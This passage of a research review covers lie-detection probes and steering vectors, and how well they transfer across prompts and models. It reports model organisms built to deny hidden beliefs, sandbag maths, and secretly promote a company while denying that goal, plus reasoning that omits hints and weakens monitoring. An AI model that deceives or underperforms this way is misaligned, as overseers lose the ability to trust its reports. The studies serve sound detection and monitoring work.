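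The researchers held their own organisms to a stricter standard, keeping only responses where the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also looked for the belief in tasks unlike the training data, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of such cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. A model with the belief wouldn't necessarily reach 100%, because many of the tasks have acceptable answers that don't use it.

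The check on written reasoning gave the reasoning judge an advantage, because a trained lie entered the test only if it was revealed in the reasoning that the judge reads. Cooney and colleagues say that the judge's score of 0.82 is partly an artefact of this selection. The judge also depends on informative reasoning. On prompted lies it scored 0.97 and 0.95 on the two Qwen models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering.

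Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in testing lie detectors. To label a denial as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every verified test therefore contains only lies that at least one method can already detect. These tests can't include lies that leave no trace in the reasoning or in other tasks, although such lies matter most if future models learn to hide what they are doing.

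Evidence from actions can make the test less circular. If a model picks feminine verb forms in a translation task but denies knowing the user's gender, its behaviour contradicts its claim. But this still assumes that the belief in the translation task is also present during the denial, and the Gemini experiment shows that what a model seems to believe can easily change with context.

A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general can still help an auditor who only wants a hint about where to investigate. Cooney and colleagues think current methods could plausibly provide such hints. They think claims such as "this model almost certainly has no hidden goal" are well out of reach, because making them requires knowing how often the detector misses real lies.

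### Probes with more training data

Probes can detect lying in the AISI organisms. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Each transcript was labelled from its own text, for example because the model contradicts a fact given earlier. They tested the probes on the seven types of AISI organism and one of their own, all built on the newer Qwen model. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers.

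Hollinsworth and colleagues' main probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the maths one. At a threshold that flags at most 2% of each organism's honest answers, it caught a median of 40% of lies. Simpler linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90, against 0.91 for the main probe, so the good results weren't due to the main probe's complexity. A baseline that only compared the model's own probabilities for a confession and a denial also had a median of 0.91. They again trained separate probes for each organism and kept only lies that a reasoning monitor had flagged, so the selection problem remains.

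Their own model organism allows a cleaner test. It secretly promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but behaves normally with free users. It denies the goal to both groups, so the same denial is a lie with enterprise customers and true with free users. When the probe was tested on separating these denials from honest denials of other goals, its AUROC was 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free users. A probe that detected only lies would score about 0.5 for free users, so this one seems to react partly to the topic. At the 2% threshold, though, it flagged 94% of the lies and only 2% of the true denials.

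The probe's failure on the maths organism is hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right and the labels wrong, because the model may not believe that it underperforms when nothing in the conversation brings this up. When they had the organism answer a maths question first, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the extra turn also puts an example of the behaviour into the transcript. That makes the lie more like those in the probe's training data, which could equally explain the rise.

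### Training data and components that transfer

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. They count a false statement in character as a lie if the model contradicts it when acting as a normal assistant. First, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so true answers came from an assistant prompt and false ones from a character prompt. Then they put both answers after the character prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave away the label. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

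| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, contrasting instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| DYL | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two probes were trained on data where the system prompt predicts the label, and both fell below chance. The DolusChat probe, from Cundy and Gleave, was trained on honest and dishonest replies to identical prompts, and its performance barely changed. However, its AUROC was only 0.032 on a different test, where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it, so it seems to have scored instruction-following as truthfulness.

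Von Klinski and colleagues' training data for their own probe also includes cases where the instructions demand a false answer, so that truthfulness and obedience don't always coincide. The probe passed all their tests, but they had designed its training data around the weaknesses those tests check for. It is also debatable whether statements made in character should count as lies, since a detector of deceptive intent arguably shouldn't react to acting.

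One remedy is better training data, and another is to discard the parts of the activations that don't transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They split the activations into *principal components*, the directions along which the training activations vary most, kept the first 100, and retrained the probe on a small selection of them.

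The researchers chose the components in two ways. The first was a search that used labelled examples from the new dataset to find the components that helped most. In the second, which used no data from that dataset, a language model described what each component seemed to represent, and the researchers kept the 19 it rated most likely to generalise.

| New dataset | All activations | Chosen by a language model | Chosen with labels from the new dataset | New probe trained on the new dataset |
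|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report that conceals insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

When limited to the right components, a probe trained only on role-play came close to one trained on the new dataset, so the original failure didn't mean the information was missing. But the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, so those weights don't identify which components to keep. On a third dataset, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

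The experiment covers one small model and one source of training lies. The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap to the search's results on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance. The search needs labelled examples of the new kind of lie, and developers don't have those for lies that a model learned to tell on its own.

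## Steering vectors on new prompts, and the same recipe on new models

Steering vectors change a model's activations, whereas probes only read them. A test of a steering vector therefore has to show that the model's behaviour changes as intended and that the vector's specific direction causes the change. Researchers have run such tests on new prompts, and on new models with the vector rebuilt for each model.

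### How researchers build a steering vector

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe a popular recipe called *contrastive activation addition*. It starts from $N$ questions $x_i$, each with one answer $y_i^+$ that shows the behaviour and another, $y_i^-$, that doesn't. The model reads each question with each answer attached, and the researchers record the activation $a_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, at the answer token. They average the differences, then add the result to the model's activations as it runs:

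$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a_\ell(x_i,y_i^+) - a_\ell(x_i,y_i^-)\big], \qquad a_\ell' = a_\ell + \lambda v_\ell.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions of a question share, such as its topic. Researchers also randomise whether A or B marks the behaviour, so that the vector doesn't just encode a letter.

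Researchers usually choose the layer, strength and prompt format by trying options on the source model. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and settled on layer 13 for Llama-2-7B and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) ran a similar search for seven behaviours in four models. The best layers were between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, but between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has only 28.

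The steering strength doesn't transfer either, because the typical size of an activation varies between layers and models. A vector of length 2 is 20% as long as an activation of length 10, but only 2% as long as one of length 100.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies mostly reported average effects. In 2024, Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs, using 40 multiple-choice datasets on subjects such as sycophancy and attitudes to AI risk. For each question, they measured how fast the model's preference for the intended answer changed as they increased the steering strength $\lambda$. In several datasets, steering reduced that preference on almost half of the questions.

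An average can hide opposite effects on different questions. Suppose that showing the behaviour moves the activation by +1 along some axis for 60% of questions and by −1 for the other 40%. The mean difference is +0.2. Adding it moves every activation in the positive direction, which helps on 60% of the questions and does harm on the rest.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was A, and others when it was B, even though the training data contained both equally often.

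Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors to prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. When steering worked well on a dataset's original prompts, it mostly worked well on the new ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effect was weaker on average. The vectors tended to carry over less well when the added instruction changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot. That correlation was weak, but it suggests a problem, because developers often want to steer a model towards something it seldom does.

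### What predicts reliability

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause in the training activations. It used Llama-2-7B and 36 of these datasets, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

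Two measurements predicted which datasets would steer well. The first is how closely the individual differences point in the same direction as their average. In the example above, 40% of the differences point the opposite way. The second is how far apart the activations for the two kinds of answer are along the vector, relative to their spread. Datasets that scored high on either measurement had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

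Braun and colleagues built steering vectors with seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a ready-made answer. The vectors performed about equally well, even though those for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

With 200 or more training questions, a new random sample produced almost exactly the same vector, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the unreliability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple a way to represent many behaviours.

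*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to conflict with this. Across 50 behaviours, it found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference between positive and negative activations and the quality of steering. But that measurement apparently doesn't account for how spread out the activations are within each group. Two groups whose means are 4 apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 4, while groups whose means are 2 apart hardly overlap if each has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both results can therefore be right. Braun and colleagues' predictors still need testing on other models and on free text, since the evidence for them comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions.

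### Rebuilding the vector in another model

Some behaviours seem easier to steer than others, regardless of the model. When Tan and colleagues built separate vectors for Llama and Qwen, the two models' results across datasets had a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a similar result using a score that is high when a concept lines up with the model's output. Scores computed on a Gemma model predicted which concepts would steer well in a Qwen model (correlation 0.85) and a Llama model (0.88).

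These correlations compare only how the behaviours rank, so they can be high even if steering hardly works in one of the two models. For example, if steering shifts three behaviours by 10, 20 and 30 points in one model and by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points in another, the rank correlation is 1.

Raj used the same recipe to build new vectors for each of four models. He chose the layer and strength on validation data, then froze both before the final test. He limited the strength so that scores on three general benchmarks would not fall by more than a set amount. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 17 percentage points in Llama 2, 16 in Mistral, 9 in Llama 3.1 and 8 in Qwen2.5.

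The results were less consistent outside the original questions. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-processing research and tested them on the other subject. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and 9 of those were statistically significant. Vectors that had clearly worked on their own subject kept a median of 46.5% of their effect on the other.

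When the models wrote free text, steering for or against sycophancy worked as intended, but both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector made hallucination slightly worse. Accuracy on grade-school maths, which wasn't protected, fell by about 10 points on average, even though the loss on each protected benchmark was limited to 3 points.

*Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods, none of which used mean-difference vectors, on 36 models from 14 families. Several families showed no improvement or got worse, even after considerable tuning.

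### A vector for honest reasoning

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that a steering-vector recipe worked in one model but not in two others. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. They computed the vector as the average difference in activations between responses that mentioned the hint and those that didn't.

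In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The share that followed the hint hardly changed (32% to 35%). Among responses that followed the hint, the share that did not mention it fell from 31% to 5%. Mentions of the professor rose less on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles (10 points), and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (6 points).

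Nguyen and colleagues then rebuilt the vector in Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 4B. With the professor hint, the effect was near zero on MMLU and BBH in both models. They tried all four kinds of hint only on GPQA:

| Hint | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford professor | +2 | +5 | +6 |
| XML metadata | −7 | −2 | +4 |
| Hint about the grader | +2 | +6 | +1 |
| Unethical insider tip | −1 | −4 | +18 |
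| All four together | −1 | +1 | +7 |

*Change in the share of responses that mention the hint, in percentage points.*

The vector did change what Qwen wrote. With the insider tip, 11% of its responses began to mention the hint and 15% stopped mentioning it. Qwen's result was better than the larger Gemma model's for the hint about the grader and almost as good for the professor hint, although each result is based on fewer than 150 questions. A team that had tried only the professor hint on GPQA might have concluded that the recipe worked equally well in both models.

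It isn't clear why the recipe failed. The larger Gemma model is the biggest of the three, so size may matter. The rule for choosing the layer could also be the cause. Nguyen and colleagues picked the layer where a probe best predicted whether a response would mention the hint, and they acknowledge that this is a weak criterion because the probes overfitted their training data. For Qwen, this led them to layers 4, 9, 24 and 25 for the four hints. Raj chose layers by how well steering worked there, and his choices for each model fell within a narrow band.

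Steering at a layer may also fail to change something that a probe can detect there. On MMLU, the Qwen probes had a higher average AUROC than the Gemma-3 12B probes (0.89 versus 0.82), but steering worked only in the Gemma model.

Within Gemma-3 12B, by contrast, the finished vectors transferred well. A vector built from one hint worked about as well on another hint as the vector built for it, and the same was true across datasets. Over all three models, a transferred vector's effect on a new hint had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect of that hint's own vector, but only 0.11 with its effect on the hint it came from. Some of the 0.87 comes from measuring both effects on the same questions. The correlation was 0.41 when they were measured on separate halves of the questions, though smaller samples explain part of that drop.

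### Why a random vector belongs in the test

If the effect depends on where researchers apply a vector and hardly at all on which vector they use, many different vectors might work. Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors by directly optimising them to make the model mention hints. These were almost at right angles to the mean-difference vectors but worked about as well. The experiments had no comparison other than the model without steering, so they don't show whether a random vector of the same size would have had some of the same effect.

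An undirected disturbance seems unlikely to fully explain the MMLU result. It should cause many changes in both directions, but 29% of Gemma-3 12B's responses started mentioning the professor and only 3% stopped. On GPQA, 22% started and 16% stopped, which looks much more like an undirected disturbance.

Kirtane and Huang (2026) did run the comparison in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*. They gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. Their vector was the average difference between activations for the same text in that language and in English, and they hoped adding it would improve accuracy. They tested it on XNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and MGSM, a set of maths problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over languages.

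| Model and test | No steering | Random vector | The language's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XNLI | 61.4 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XNLI | 74.8 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, XNLI | 72.7 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MGSM | 61.0 | 62.4 | 65.9 |

On XNLI, random vectors produced about 70% of the gain in the first two models and a third of it in the last. On MGSM they produced 29%, so most of that gain depended on the right direction. The vector for the most distant language did no better on MGSM than a random one (62.1%).

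Kirtane and Huang attribute the random vectors' success to tuning. For each language they tried 96 combinations of six layers, four strengths and four choices of which tokens to steer, and kept the one that did best on validation data. Luck alone would raise the validation score but not, on average, the score on new test questions, so steering with a random vector probably does help a little at some settings, and the search finds those settings.

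Kirtane and Huang report that in Qwen2.5-7B, vectors built from MGSM worked as well on XNLI as vectors built from XNLI itself. They raised accuracy by 0.8 points, from 75.2% to 76.0%, over seven languages. But random vectors raised XNLI accuracy by 0.5 points in the same model, over 14 languages. Most of the apparent transfer may therefore be a benefit that any well-tuned perturbation would give. The same doubt arises when someone maps a finished vector from one model into another and compares the result only with the unsteered model.

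Raj's random controls, by contrast, had almost no average effect. The main reason may be that he applied them at the layer and strength chosen for the real vector, without searching for the best settings for the controls. Averaging over 20 random directions can also hide sizeable individual effects, because increases and decreases cancel out. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), for example, a single random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. At the first strength, steering up and steering down differed from the random direction by +23.7 and −17.8 points. Compared with no steering, the differences were about +17.1 and −24.4, so which direction looks easier to steer depends on the baseline.

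Giving the random vector the same length as the real one may not be enough, since two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (2026) proposes matching their effect on unrelated outputs instead. Another common control rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within pairs. Much of the original direction can survive this, because the swaps mostly shorten the vector and researchers then rescale it to full length. Raj used both controls, and his real vectors still had much larger average effects. In Llama 3.1, though, only 53% of them clearly beat their label-swapped versions. He ran these controls only on multiple-choice questions, so they don't explain why steering in either direction increased hallucination in free text.

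A steering vector can also outperform random vectors without controlling the intended behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The steering vectors' standardised advantage was 4.9 in the original answer format and about zero with the answers reversed.

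## Moving probes and steering vectors into a different model

A probe or steering vector works only in its source model's coordinates, so it can't simply be copied into an unrelated model. Models differ in activation size, which is 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. They also differ in depth, so layer 20 may be near the end of one model and in the middle of another. Even two models with the same activation size and depth generally use different coordinates.

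Bakker and Louizos tested this last case with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Probes copied from one model to the other averaged an AUROC of 0.48 on multiple-choice trivia questions, while probes used on their own models averaged 0.966 across the study. The copied probes' scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, as one would expect from arbitrary directions, which can separate two groups by luck and are as likely to rank them backwards as forwards.

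Researchers can work around the problem by learning a map that converts one model's activations into the other's, or by describing each input in terms that don't depend on the axes of either model's activation space.

### Learned maps between activation spaces

To fit a map, researchers run the same text through both models and record the activations in pairs. Let $h_S(x)$ and $h_T(x)$ be the source and target models' activations for text $x$ at two chosen layers. An *affine* map consists of a matrix $A$ and a constant vector $p$, chosen to make the average error $\lVert A\,h_S(x) + p - h_T(x)\rVert$ small, so that

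$$h_T(x) \approx A\,h_S(x) + p.$$

A steering vector $v_S$ is a difference between two average activations, so the constant cancels and the target model's version is $A v_S$. A probe needs a map in the other direction. If $B$ and $q$ convert the target's activations into the source's, the old probe scores the target with

$$w^\top\big(B\,h_T(x) + q\big) + b = (B^\top w)^\top h_T(x) + (w^\top q + b),$$

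which is an ordinary linear probe with new weights $B^\top w$. No labels from the target model go into it. Duan's realignment of old probes after an update uses the same idea between two versions of one model.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted such a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, using layers at a similar relative depth. They then moved steering vectors from the small model to the large one and compared them with vectors built in the large model. On the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues had used, the large model's preferences under the two kinds of vector were highly correlated across questions for most tasks.

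That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a useless vector would produce a high one. At zero steering strength the two sets of preferences are identical by definition, and at low strengths they mostly reflect preferences the model already had. Bello and colleagues' formula also adds $p$ to each mapped vector, which gives all of them a common component unrelated to the behaviour. A random vector put through the same map would have been a useful comparison. Bello and colleagues note that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues, which mainly used a nonlinear map, had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

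### Model stitching

*Model stitching* is a stricter test of a map. It runs the first layers of one model, converts the activations with the map, and feeds them into the later layers of the other model. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) did this with three pairs of models, training the affine maps for both directions together. The table gives the error in predicting the next token (cross-entropy loss, lower is better).

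| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every stitched model did worse than either of the two models it was made from, though only barely in one GPT-2 case. Chen and colleagues regard these losses as close to the originals, but with the small Gemma model first, the loss was 0.76 higher than the small model's own. This means the stitched model typically gave the correct next token less than half the probability that the small model gave it.

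A map that loses that much can still work for a particular probe or vector. On eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to the larger model's activations through the map was about as accurate on average as a probe trained on the larger model.

Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues built vectors that make a Gemma model reply in another European language, then moved them between the 2B and 9B models. The moved vectors worked on average, but the results fell into two groups, with some languages' vectors working about as well as the model's own and others doing almost nothing. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

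They also moved whole sparse autoencoders, which were clearly worse than ones trained on the new model. But for the Pythia pair, further training that started from the moved autoencoders needed 30% to 50% less computation to reach a given quality. The map between models can be much less accurate when an old artifact will be trained further than when it will be used unchanged.

### Maps from token embeddings

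In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models without recording any activations. A language model stores an output vector for each token in its vocabulary and chooses the next token by comparing its last activation with these vectors. Lee and colleagues took the output vectors for 100,000 tokens in both models, used least squares to fit a matrix that maps one set to the other, and applied that matrix to steering vectors from the middle layers.

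Steering vectors transferred surprisingly well within the Llama 3 family. Vectors from the 1B and 3B models for traits such as sycophancy and short-sightedness mostly shifted the 8B model's answers in much the same way as its own vectors did. This is probably because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a push towards certain tokens in a middle layer can persist to the final layer. A vector that works mainly by promoting certain tokens should therefore transfer better than one that works by affecting later computation.

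The method depends on the two models having similarly arranged token embeddings. Lee and colleagues checked this by computing the similarity between every pair of 20,000 tokens in each model and correlating the results across models. The correlations were high for GPT-2 and for Llama 3's output vectors, but low for Gemma 2. Yet the two activation-based studies had moved steering vectors within the Gemma 2 family with some success, so a poor match between embeddings doesn't rule out a usable map between activations.

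All three studies stayed within families whose models share a tokenizer. If two models split text differently, their tokens have no simple one-to-one pairing that could be used to fit a map between the models.

### Maps that mix several layers

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, worked across model families, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They avoided the tokenizer problem by using only the activations at the last token of each prompt. To reconstruct a layer, their method, MATCHA, takes a weighted average of all layers of the other model, rather than assuming that the layer has one counterpart. The weights depend on the prompt. MATCHA then converts the average with a transformation that all layers share.

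MATCHA was tested on probes that detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions. Each probe was applied to another model's activations after MATCHA had converted them. The table compares MATCHA with a simpler map that pairs layers at the same relative depth. "Matched" is the share of prompts for which the converted activation was closer to the real activation for the same prompt than to that for any other prompt.

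| Probe built on | Matched, fixed layers | Matched, MATCHA | Probe AUC, fixed layers | Probe AUC, MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | 75.7% | 84.7% | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| A model of similar size | 72.7% | 83.3% | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| A larger model | 68.6% | 80.8% | 0.664 | 0.693 |

MATCHA had the best result in every row, but the probes still performed poorly in absolute terms. In the first row, matching improved by nine points while the AUC barely changed, so a better map doesn't necessarily produce a better probe.

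A map between two models' activations can do well on its training objective and still lose the information a probe needs. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with a variance of 99 for the topic of the text and 1 for the property the probe detects. A map that reproduces the topic perfectly but loses the other direction explains 99% of the variance, yet the probe's AUC is 0.5, the same as chance.

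A perfect map would cause a different problem for probes that predict what a model will do. Suppose a large model can answer a question correctly and a small one can't. A perfect map turns the small model's activations into the ones the large model would have had, so the probe predicts a correct answer. That prediction is right for the large model, but the operator wanted one for the small model. Probes for properties of the text itself, such as whether a request is harmful, don't have this problem.

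Sudakov and colleagues also need a separate map for each ordered pair of models, so their seven models took 42 maps.

### Angles to a shared set of anchors

The distance-based probes that Bakker and Louizos used on maths problems avoid learning a map at all. Their reference examples, called *anchors*, are ordinary examples from the training data. The steps are:

1. Run the $k$ anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$ through the source model. For each one, join the activations from all layers into one long vector $g(a_i)$, which has 131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B.
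2. For each training input $x$, compute the angle between $g(x)$ and each anchor's vector. The resulting list is the probe's input:

$$R(x) = \big[s(g(x), g(a_1)), \dots, s(g(x), g(a_k))\big], \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

3. Fit a linear probe to these lists with labels from the source model, then freeze it.
4. Run the same anchors once through the target model, compute the same list of angles for each new input, and apply the frozen probe.

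The list always has $k$ entries (300 for trivia and maths, 600 for safety), whatever the model's width or depth. The target model needs no labels or training.

For example, suppose one model places an input at (1, 0) and two anchors at (1, 1) and (0, 1), while another places the same input at (0, 0, 2) and the anchors at (0, 3, 3) and (5, 0, 0). The angles are 45° and 90° in both models, so the probe receives the same values from each. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change the angles, but stretching some axes more than others or adding the same vector to every activation does. The method therefore works only to the extent that the angles between examples are similar in the two models.

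For trivia and safety, Bakker and Louizos used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, testing each model with probes from the other five. They report the average over all five source probes and the result for the probe that worked best on the other source models. On the Llama and Mistral pair where copied probes had averaged 0.48 on trivia, anchored probes averaged 0.94.

### What the 85% average leaves out

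The headline result is that moved probes keep at least 85% of the same-model AUROC above chance, on average. The share kept is

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{moved}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{same model}} - 0.5}.$$

The figure is for selected source probes, and it is the lowest of four task averages. The published scores give lower shares for an average source probe:

| What the probe predicts | Average source probe | Selected source probe |
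|---|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose | 98% | 99% |
| Which answer is correct | 89% | 91% |
| Whether the model's response is unsafe | 76% | 85% |
| Whether a maths solution will be right | 79% | 88% |

Selecting among probes requires labelled data from several other models, but no labels from the target. A team with only one source model can't do this, so the left-hand column is the better guide to the results it would get.

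Averaging over datasets hides more. For predicting the correct one of two answers, these are the scores with an average source probe:

| Questions | Models' own accuracy | Same-model probe | Moved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 95.8% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.4% | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 68.8% | 0.891 | 0.725 |

On TruthfulQA the AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, leaving only about 58% of the margin over chance. Selecting the source probe raised the score only to 0.731. Bakker and Louizos attribute the gap mainly to Llama-3.2-3B, where moved probes averaged 0.464, although a probe trained on that model worked well. But the other five targets must have averaged about 0.78, so the loss wasn't confined to one model.

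The moved probes scored higher on models that answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.976 across models and datasets. Bakker and Louizos conclude that transfer is less reliable for weak target models. A simpler explanation is that the moved probes mostly detect which answer the model is about to give. That signal transfers almost perfectly, and it can be mistaken for knowledge of the truth when the model is usually right. A probe that detected only the chosen letter would score about as high as the model's accuracy, or somewhat higher if it also detected the model's confidence. The moved probes' scores fit this pattern. On TruthfulQA, the same-model probes clearly detect more than the chosen answer, but most of that extra signal was lost in the move.

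A test on Llama models of different sizes is consistent with the same explanation. The 1B model's probe scored 0.682 on the 1B model but 0.948 on the 70B model, where the 70B model's own probe scored 0.960. The 70B model's probe scored 0.505 on the 1B model.

For safety monitoring, the models responded to prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled the responses. The probes predicted these labels from activations. The recall figures are for a 10% false-positive rate.

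| Dataset and measure | Same-model probe | Average source probe | Selected source probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, AUROC | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| BeaverTails, recall | 82.0% | 55.4% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat, AUROC | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Toxic-chat, recall | 65.9% | 47.7% | 53.0% |

On average, probes moved from another model missed 45% of unsafe BeaverTails responses, while probes built on the target model missed 18%. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also assumes that someone can set the right threshold on the target model. An operator who kept the source model's threshold could do worse, as Shire and Kim found after ordinary updates.

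How well a probe transfers also depends on the direction of the move. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829, but one moved the other way scored 0.429, worse than guessing. Moves within a model family did only slightly better than moves between families, averaging 0.849 against 0.808 over both safety datasets.

### Models from outside the pool

Bakker and Louizos then chose a fixed set of source probes and applied them to three models from other developers. The AUROC in brackets is for a probe trained on the new model itself.

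| Target model | Correct trivia answer | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.902 | 0.792 (0.951) | 0.876 (0.896) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.936 | 0.630 (0.856) | 0.726 (0.869) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.944 | 0.575 (0.852) | 0.669 (0.731) |

The trivia probes did at least as well here as inside the original pool, but most of the safety probes did much worse. The BeaverTails scores are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' responses were unsafe, or roughly 2 to 10 in a test set of 200. OLMo gave about ten times as many unsafe responses on Toxic-chat as on BeaverTails, and on Toxic-chat the moved probe did nearly as well as OLMo's own probe.

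GPT-OSS-20B had the highest trivia score of the three models and the lowest safety scores, and the moved maths probes performed close to chance on it. If one probe works well on a new model, that is therefore little evidence that another will. Bakker and Louizos suggest that GPT-OSS's design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts, may have contributed to the maths failure, but the comparison can't separate this from other differences between the models.

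### Whether models converge on common representations

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that models converge on a common way of representing the world as they become more capable. Two examples that are close together in one model's activations should then be close together in another's, even if the models use different axes. If the hypothesis were fully true of today's models, anchored probes would transfer with almost no loss.

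The best evidence that different models share structure comes from an experiment by Bakker and Louizos. They hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them across two models using only the distances between the anchors. They recovered 20.7% of the identities, against 0.16% by chance, so the models share a good deal of structure. When the two models came from the same family, they recovered 20.6% on BeaverTails and 46.8% on Toxic-chat, but when the models came from different families, they recovered only 10.3% and 5.3%. Models in the same family share much of their training data and design, so some of the agreement may come from that overlap rather than from convergence on a universal structure.

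Bello and colleagues suggest that similarly trained models use different parts of one universal set of features. As evidence, they fitted a linear map between the sparse-autoencoder dictionaries of the two Gemma models and found an error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. This result isn't convincing. If each of the 16,384 dictionary entries has length 1, as is usual, the dictionary has a norm of 128, and a fit with 3,584 inputs would reduce the error to about 113 even if the dictionaries were unrelated. The random matrices may have given a larger error only because their entries were larger.

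The transfer results support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which models share a rough arrangement of examples but differ in details that some probes depend on. The rough arrangement is enough to find the answer a model is about to give, though it did not suffice to predict errors in GPT-OSS's maths.

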